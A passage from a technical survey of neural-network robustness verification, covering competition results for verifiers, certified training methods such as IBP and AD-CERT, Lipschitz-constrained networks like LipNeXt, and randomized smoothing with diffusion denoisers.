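NNV and its Python successor n2v can switch to a statistical method for networks that are too large for exact analysis. They run the network on sampled inputs and calculate a range that contains its outputs with a stated probability. The computing time depends only on how long the network takes to run, so the method works with any architecture. The competition results list proofs and statistical results together in a single column for proved properties, so someone who needs a proof has to check which method NNV or n2v used.

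SobolBox's "proved" answers, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound", don't have even a statistical guarantee. The tool tests points spread evenly over the permitted inputs, then searches near the ones with the most extreme outputs. If the lowest margin it finds is 0.2, it reports the property as proved, even though an input it never tried might have a margin of −0.1. Unlike bound propagation, sampling can only make the estimated range of outputs too narrow.

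SobolBox's "proved" answers earn points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. It got full marks on LinearizeNN, a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, with 59 "proved" answers and one counterexample. On the cGAN benchmark, the organisers marked two of its answers wrong. Its counterexamples are as good as any other tool's, because anyone can check them by running the network.

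### What the scores leave out

Competition problems are harder than those in an ordinary test set. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each of six networks with certified training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, it solved 95% of the 60,000 problems. Kaulen then chose ten pictures per network, including three that it had failed to solve and three that had taken it more than 100 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems (63%), a far lower rate than a user can expect on a whole test set.

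Filtering a benchmark's problems can also hide false proofs. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. The designers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its score of 100 on this benchmark is weak evidence for choosing it.

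The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including this one. The tool's two lowest scores came on two of those seven, so the team's role in proposing benchmarks may not explain the tool's win.

A bigger problem for users is that developers know the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and asks people to use the main version for anything else. A low score can also come from a small mistake. Agate, for example, scored zero after a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

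König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers, mostly from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, with their default settings on 79 networks. Each verifier had an hour per image, with 100 images per network. The table gives the results of the three GPU tools on ReLU networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012. "Only this tool" counts the problems that neither of the other two solved.

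| Tool | Digits: solved, of 2,500 | Digits: only this tool | CIFAR-10: solved, of 2,500 | CIFAR-10: only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most digit problems, yet the other two tools together solved every one of them. On CIFAR-10 BaDNB was clearly ahead, although it had been the weakest on digits. Some of these differences come from software faults and unsupported layers: both α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with unexplained errors on some CIFAR-10 networks. The CIFAR-10 figures also mostly measure how well the tools find counterexamples, since only 102 of the 2,364 problems that at least one tool solved were proofs.

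Because the tools solve different problems, running two can work better than running one for longer. On CIFAR-10, the CPU tools Neurify and VeriNet solved 915 and 841 problems with an hour each. Running both for half an hour solved 963.

König found that the tools complemented each other much less in the 2022 competition results, where α,β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools. König attributes the difference mainly to the study's larger and more varied set of networks, 79 compared with 17, but tuning probably contributed too. Even in 2022, Marabou, running on a CPU, solved 36 problems on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved.

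### A short guide by network type and size

The 2026 results suggest these starting points. The vision-transformer row leaves out ACT for the reason given above.

| Network | Parameters | Try first | Problems solved | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU, five inputs (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck or PyRAT | 186 of 186 | CORA, 184 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck | 152 of 180 | NeuralSAT, 151 |
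| Residual image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | α,β-CROWN | 160 of 200 | Vibecheck, 158 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN | 18 of 18 | Vibecheck, 16 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | α,β-CROWN | 123 of 200 | Vibecheck, 111 |
| Electricity-grid models with sines and sigmoids | 4,000 to 680,000 | α,β-CROWN | 68 of 69 | Vibecheck, 66 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of 1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | α,β-CROWN | 36 of 45, all counterexamples | Vibecheck, 22 |

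A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but failed on more than a third of the transformer problems, whose networks are about 2,000 times smaller.

For some users, other needs will matter more than the ranking:

- **No GPU:** PyRAT came third in 2025 on the machine without one.
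- **No commercial licence:** n2v is fully open source, and SuperSimple is enough for many easy problems. α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for some problems.
- **Graph networks or video:** NNV supports both.
- **A controller together with the system it steers:** CORA and NNV can analyse how the two behave over time. VNN-COMP doesn't test this, but Sasaki describes a sister competition, ARCH-COMP, that does.

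## Training a network that can be certified

Even the best verifiers can prove very little about most networks that were not trained for certification. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.47% of the test digits correctly, and 98.97% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A complete verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten digits and certified none of them.

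The network is probably robust on most of those digits, but its unstable neurons make this hard to prove. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by running 50 noisy copies of each digit through a network and noting which neurons switched between on and off. Certified training produced a network with about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong form of adversarial training did.

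Two methods make a network easier to certify: certified training, usually for ℓ∞ changes, and building in a Lipschitz bound, usually for ℓ2 changes. Both tend to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### The worst-case loss

Training a classifier normally means minimising its cross-entropy loss, which is high when a wrong class scores close to or above the right one. For a picture of class y with scores s, the loss is:

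ordinary loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), summed over every wrong class i

Certified training replaces each score with its least favourable limit over the perturbation ball. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) gives the formula for interval bound propagation (IBP), which takes these limits from interval bounds:

worst-case loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(upper limit of sᵢ − lower limit of s_y))

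A picture of a cat might score 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", which gives an ordinary loss of 0.22. If the intervals allow each score to move by 1 in either direction, "cat" could fall to 3.1 while "dog" rose to 3.6 and "truck" to 1.3. The worst-case loss is then ln(1 + e^0.5 + e^−1.8), or about 1.03.

Training can lower this loss by widening the gaps between the scores or by narrowing the intervals. If the intervals shrank to 0.5 on each side, the loss would fall to 0.51. When the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, every exponent in the sum is negative, so the intervals alone are enough to certify the picture.

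Training is unstable if it uses the full radius from the start, so Sven Gowal and colleagues raised the radius gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the training data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how later researchers shortened this phase with better starting weights, an added penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

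### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks than training with intervals, the loosest of the common bounds. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because a tighter method such as CROWN should give a more accurate worst-case loss and therefore a better network.

One explanation, which Nikola Jovanović and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights barely change. For example, if a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, CROWN's rule for choosing slopes gives the lower line a slope of 0, so the lower limit on the neuron's output is 0. If the range becomes −1 to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the lower limit drops to −1. The interval limit is 0 in both cases. Such jumps disrupt gradient-based training, which lowers the loss a little with each small step.

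Another explanation is that the network adapts to the intervals. Intervals were loose on the earlier two-neuron network because they didn't account for the effects of x₂ partly cancelling. Minimising the interval loss discourages weights whose effects cancel like this. The intervals on the trained network then come close to the exact limits, but the network can represent fewer useful functions, which lowers its accuracy.

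Mao and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the width of the IBP intervals with that of the tightest possible intervals. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, which suggests that plain IBP restricts the weights more than necessary. At large radii, there was no clear pattern.

The paradox also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output, had higher certified accuracy than IBP in three of the five settings that Mao and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though, it certified 32.59% of pictures, compared with 35.28% for IBP.

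### Mixing attack and interval losses

An attack such as PGD gives a loss that is never above the true worst case, and intervals give one that is never below it:

attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ interval loss

Adversarial training minimises the attack loss and IBP the interval loss. Most recent methods minimise something in between.

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two:

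loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

Suppose the attack loss for a picture is 0.4, the interval loss is 8.4 and the true worst-case loss is 0.6. Setting α to 0.025 makes the combined loss exactly 0.6. The best α differs between pictures and nobody knows the true loss, so developers choose one α by experiment.

SABR, published by Mark Müller and colleagues in 2023, computes intervals over a smaller box. If the full box has a radius of 8/255 and the smaller one 2/255, SABR first runs an attack within 6/255 of the original picture. It then computes the interval loss over the smaller box, centered on the point the attack found. This box lies entirely inside the full one, and its input intervals are a quarter as wide. TAPS instead uses intervals for the first layers of the network and an attack for the rest.

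These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier produces them separately after training.

### CTBench and adversarial distillation

Until recently, papers on certified training mostly compared new methods with results from older papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, runs all the methods in one library with the same architecture and verifier. It also corrects errors in how earlier implementations handled batch normalisation, and tunes every method's settings.

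CTBench improved the results of almost every method and narrowed the differences between them. On digits with a radius of 0.3, the best method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 percentage points in previously published results to 0.15 in CTBench.

The methods also tend to fail on the same inputs, which suggests that some inputs are hard for all of them. Mao and colleagues trained six networks for a radius of 0.1, each with a different method, and tried to certify 10,000 digits for each network. They could not certify 93 of the digits for any network, whereas practically every digit would have been certified for at least one if the failures had been independent. At a radius of 0.3, the number was 452.

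In June 2026 Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, added a teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, starts with an adversarially trained network. A second network, the student, has the same architecture and minimises this loss:

loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on the original picture, student on the attacked picture) + α × interval loss

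The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20%, the student's ideal margin between them is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With an ordinary label of "cat", a larger margin always lowers the attack loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and therefore easier to combine with intervals.

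The weight α has to be small but not too small. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

The table compares AD-CERT with three methods from CTBench and with CC-DIST, De Palma's method for learning from a robust teacher. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. The second column gives only the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture after standard training.

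| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Standard training | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.18 / 98.37 | – | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 93.90 | – | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
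| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The drop in ordinary accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and the radius. With AD-CERT, it is a quarter of a percentage point for digits at a radius of 0.1, 12 points for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and almost 38 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

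AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but its lead is small. On digits at 0.1, it beats the best earlier method, TAPS, by 0.01 points, which is one digit in 10,000. On TinyImageNet, CC-DIST's ordinary accuracy is 3.7 points higher than AD-CERT's and its certified accuracy is only 0.3 points lower, so many users would probably prefer it.

Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher and settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. Much of that gap may come from tuning, because they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and De Palma reached 64.60% with CC-DIST. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap.

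### Comparing whole trade-offs

Most methods have a setting that trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so a single pair of accuracies is little help in judging a method. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, the set of results in which neither accuracy could be higher without lowering the other. They used an automated search to try 300 configurations per method on each benchmark, for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP.

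The search often beat published results on both ordinary and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, it improved MTL-IBP by about two percentage points on each. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by almost six points over the best earlier result. Many published comparisons had therefore partly measured how carefully researchers had tuned each method.

At the smaller radii, SABR is the better choice for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also found that other settings matter besides the weight α in MTL-IBP and the box size in SABR. For example, training on a larger radius than the one to be certified often strongly affects the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy.

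Most published figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test pictures they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a separate set of pictures for tuning, every front was worse than the one from tuning on the test set. Certified accuracy used as evidence should come from test pictures that were kept out of the tuning, and a lead of a few tenths of a point means little.

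### A radius from a Lipschitz bound

Lipschitz networks can be certified without a verifier. If a network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, changing the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most L × ε.

To change the label, an attacker has to close the margin between the top score and another one. Suppose the attack lowers the top score by a and raises the other by b. The Lipschitz bound requires a² + b² ≤ (L × ε)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, each being L × ε/√2. The margin can therefore shrink by at most √2 × L × ε, and the label can't change while this is smaller than the margin. This gives the certificate:

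certified radius = margin / (√2 × L)

For example, suppose the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and L is 1. The margin is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/1.414, or 0.283. That is just above 72/255 (0.282), a standard radius. With L = 2, the same scores would give a radius of 0.1414, just above 36/255 (0.1412).

The formula holds for any network with a known bound, but for ordinary networks it gives a radius too small to be useful. With AlexNet's bound of roughly 790,000, even a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009. A useful certificate needs both a small L and a large margin.

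The loss function can encourage a large margin. Brau and colleagues describe one that is positive only while the margin of the correct class is below √2 × L × ε:

loss = max(0, √2 × L × ε − margin)

For L = 1 and a target radius of 72/255, the required margin is 0.399. The picture above has a margin of 0.4, so its loss is zero if its label is correct. A picture with a margin of 0.3 has a loss of about 0.1. Without a target margin, a Lipschitz network can give valid certificates with radii close to zero. BRONet, a 2025 network by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues, uses a loss that puts less weight on pictures whose margin is already large, so training concentrates on the others.

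### Orthogonal layers

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying these constants over all layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant. For ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the bound is about 58. The true value may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

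Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch would lower the bound to 1, but differences along most directions would then shrink at every layer. A difference that shrinks by 10% per layer falls to about 3% of its original size after 32 layers, and the margins shrink with it.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they preserve all lengths. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the plane by about 53 degrees and turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. A chain of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is exact for these layers.

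The activation function matters too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use functions that preserve more of the differences between inputs, such as MinMax, which sorts pairs of values.

Ordinary training steps would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where the constraint enters:

- **In the loss:** A penalty grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity. Parseval networks use this method, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal.
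- **In the layer:** The program trains an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it into an orthogonal one by a formula. BRONet uses W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This W reverses some directions and leaves the rest alone. The conversion adds computation to every training step.
- **In the optimiser:** Each training step moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

A different approach is to limit the Lipschitz constant of a whole block of layers instead of each layer separately, which gives the individual layers more freedom. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) derived conditions on the weights that do this in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. On 121 tabular datasets, their networks were 3% to 13% more accurate than an earlier Lipschitz design. They did not test the method on images.

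### How LipNeXt reached two billion parameters

In *LIPNEXT*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) enforced the constraint in the optimiser and trained Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

Each step multiplies the current matrix X by a slight rotation:

new X = X × exp(A)

A is a small matrix that the program derives from the gradient. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. In two dimensions, if A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t.

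Computing matrix exponentials exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, and for a small A the first few terms of a series are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

In the two-dimensional case, this approximation multiplies squared lengths by 1 + t⁴/4. With t = 0.01, the error is 2.5 parts in a billion. Hu and colleagues add further terms for larger steps and compute the full exponential for the largest. Small errors still build up, so once per pass through the training data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

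Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which they usually do by convolution. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolution and instead shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions. It uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after the shift. Without the shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

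These operations are fast on current hardware. On eight H100 GPUs, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt network took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, a large photograph collection. BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. Part of LipNeXt's speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz bound is valid therefore depends on rounding throughout training.

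The ImageNet results below again give ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent, but for ℓ2 radii. "Extra data" means additional training images made by an image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
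| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The two results in each LipNeXt row come from separately trained models, one for each radius, so no single model has both 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8.2 percentage points more than LiResNet, a much smaller network. At 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither is trained on extra generated images, but by only half a point when BRONet is, despite having about 23 times as many parameters. Adding generated images therefore helps almost as much here as using a far larger network. The two improvements may add up, but Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result for LipNeXt with extra data.

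On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the 256-million-parameter network reached 79.2% at 36/255 and 54.9% at 108/255. A version twice as large reached 81.7% and 55.8%, with an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%.

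These radii are small, however. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels moves each value by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Kaulen and colleagues describe ordinary and certified accuracy as "inherently conflicting", and some conflict is certain when the perturbation radius ε is large enough. If two pictures of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their balls of radius ε overlap. No classifier can be correct and robust on both pictures, because it would have to give any picture in the overlap both labels.

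This argument doesn't explain most of the accuracy lost on current benchmarks. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 91.27% with standard training, 78.71% with adversarial training and 54.28% with MTL-IBP. The last two networks have similar accuracy under attack, at 35.93% and 36.02%. So about 13 of the 37 points are lost when the network has to withstand attacks, and the other 24 when it also has to be certifiable. The adversarially trained network may be less robust than the attacks suggest, but a classifier that matches its accuracy on unaltered pictures and under attack clearly exists, although nobody has found one that a verifier can also certify.

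There is a theoretical reason to think Lipschitz networks can avoid the loss. With two classes, the ideal score is the distance from the input to the boundary between them. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and gives the largest possible certificate at every input. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded set of inputs. The constraint therefore doesn't force the network to make mistakes if the classes are far enough apart. The proof covers only networks with a single output, and it doesn't show that training will find the right weights.

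Scaling experiments support the same conclusion. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. If the two were truly in conflict, they could not both rise, so the smaller networks were well short of any fundamental limit. Further gains may require much more data, though. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data for CIFAR-10 adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, 30 more points would take 64 times as much data.

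At large ℓ∞ radii, better loss functions have barely helped. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, carefully tuned plain IBP certifies 35.28% of images, and AD-CERT, published seven years after Gowal and colleagues' paper, certifies 35.84%. Changing the architecture has helped more. SortNet, a 2022 design whose neurons compute ℓ∞ distances instead of weighted sums, has a built-in Lipschitz bound in that norm. According to Melis and colleagues, it certifies 40.39% with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%, but does worse than the best ReLU networks at smaller radii. Part of the shortfall at 8/255 therefore comes from the choice of architecture, and nobody yet knows how much would remain with the best architecture.

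## Certifying by random sampling

Randomized smoothing derives a certified radius from a classifier's votes on noisy copies of an input. It needs neither a verifier nor a special architecture. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but their formula gave smaller radii than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the formula that became standard.

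The method starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and defines a new one:

g(x) = the class that f assigns most often to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian: every input value gets its own random number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute g exactly when f is a neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the input, typically 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
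2. Run f on many new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit p on the true vote share of that class. The chance that the limit is too high must be at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The first two steps use separate copies because a class that came first partly by luck would have an inflated share of the votes that selected it. Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower limit is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2.

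If all n votes agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes, the limit is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. For σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.91. With 2,000 votes, the lower limit is 0.9966 and the radius is about 1.35. The table adds cases with less favourable votes, also for σ = 0.5.

| Votes for the top class | Lower limit, 100,000 copies | Radius | Lower limit, 2,000 copies | Radius |
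|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 0.9966 | 1.35 |
| 95% | 0.948 | 0.81 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.796 | 0.41 | 0.771 | 0.37 |
| 51% | 0.505 | 0.006 | 0.475 | Abstain |

Extra copies increase the radius most when the vote is nearly unanimous, but even then it grows slowly. Raising it from 1.91 to 2.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes.

### Why the theorem holds

If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the noisy copies are spread around x + δ in the same way as they were around x. The only thing known about f is that it assigns the top class to at least a share p of the copies around x. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case, which is the classifier that meets this condition but assigns the top class to the smallest share of the copies around x + δ.

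The top class loses the most votes when it covers the points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. How much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the top class on the side the attacker is moving away from.

That reduces the problem to a single dimension. A share p of the old cloud lies on the near side of the boundary, so the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move it is closer by the length of δ, and the vote share of the top class is:

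Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. As long as the top class has more than half of the votes, no other class can overtake it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.841, for example, the radius is 0.5. At worst, a change of length 0.3 lowers the top class's vote share to about 66%, and a change of length 0.5 lowers it to 50%.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size. The radius is also the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

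### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers only the voting procedure g, not the base network f, which may have adversarial examples very close to the same input and may label the unaltered picture differently from the vote. If someone certifies a model by smoothing but then deploys f without noise and voting, the certificate does not apply to the deployed model.

Predicting with g takes fewer votes than certifying it. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds, whereas a certificate took 110 seconds. The deployed program abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the program abstain even when the certificate is valid, because a change just inside the certified radius may leave the top class with barely more than half of the votes.

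The base network also has to classify noisy pictures well, and most networks don't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 gave an accuracy of 8.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy was 63.4% after training on noisy pictures.

### Denoising with diffusion models

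Another option is to remove the noise before classifying the picture. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues put a denoiser, a network that estimates the original picture from a noisy one, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A bad denoiser lowers the vote share but can't invalidate the certificate.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. It expects pictures in the form √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture, so the program has to convert between the two:

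1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Find the step of the diffusion process at which (1 − a)/a = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy picture by √a.
4. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the original picture, and classify the result.

The diffusion model's pixel scale runs from −1 to 1. For σ = 0.5 on that scale, a is 0.8, so the program multiplies the noisy picture by 0.894. The certified radius must then be halved to apply to pixel values from 0 to 1.

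The table compares ImageNet results in percent, with ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. For each radius, both papers report the result from the best of several noise levels.

| ℓ2 radius | Network trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | Diffusion denoiser and standard classifier (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 / 49 | 82.8 / 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 57 / 37 | 77.1 / 54.3 |
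| 2.0 | 57 / 19 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 44 / 12 | 60.0 / 13.1 |

Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, and did no training of their own. At a radius of 0.5, the result is a large improvement on the best earlier method, which certified 57%. At a radius of 3.0, though, an earlier method certified 23.4%.

The result is probably weaker at large radii because diffusion models add made-up details to very noisy pictures, and some of those details belong to the wrong class. Carlini and colleagues run the model only once for the same reason. Generating a picture normally takes many steps, each adding new noise. Here that produced sharp, realistic pictures of the wrong thing, while a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures. A sampler that adds no new noise did better than either. With σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10,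 it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per picture.

Part of the improvement comes from extra training data, since the public classifiers were trained on far more images than the benchmark contains. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, one of these classifiers certified 63.0% of images, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 certified 55.7%. After a little more training on denoised images, the second classifier reached 63.8%, so the extra data helps but is not essential.

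Denoising adds computation to each vote. On an A100 GPU, the CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy pictures per second, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the certificate to denoisers that take many guided steps. According to the paper, smoothing still certifies only small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### A noise level for each input

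Increasing σ raises the maximum radius that the vote can certify, but the extra noise hides more of the picture. With 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.80 for σ = 0.25 or 1.60 for σ = 0.5.

Some pictures tolerate much more noise than others, so it would be useful to choose σ separately for each one. The danger is that an attacker might alter the input in a way that changes the choice of σ, and the theorem compares votes under a single σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They then used smoothing a second time to establish that it is:

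1. A small network looks at noisy copies of the picture and votes on which σ to use. This vote has its own certified radius, within which the choice of σ can't change.
2. The classifier votes on the label, using noise with the chosen σ. This gives a second radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

If the choice of σ is certified up to a radius of 0.6 and the label up to 0.9, the final certified radius is the smaller value, 0.6. Each vote gets half the permitted error rate, so the total chance of a false certificate is still α.

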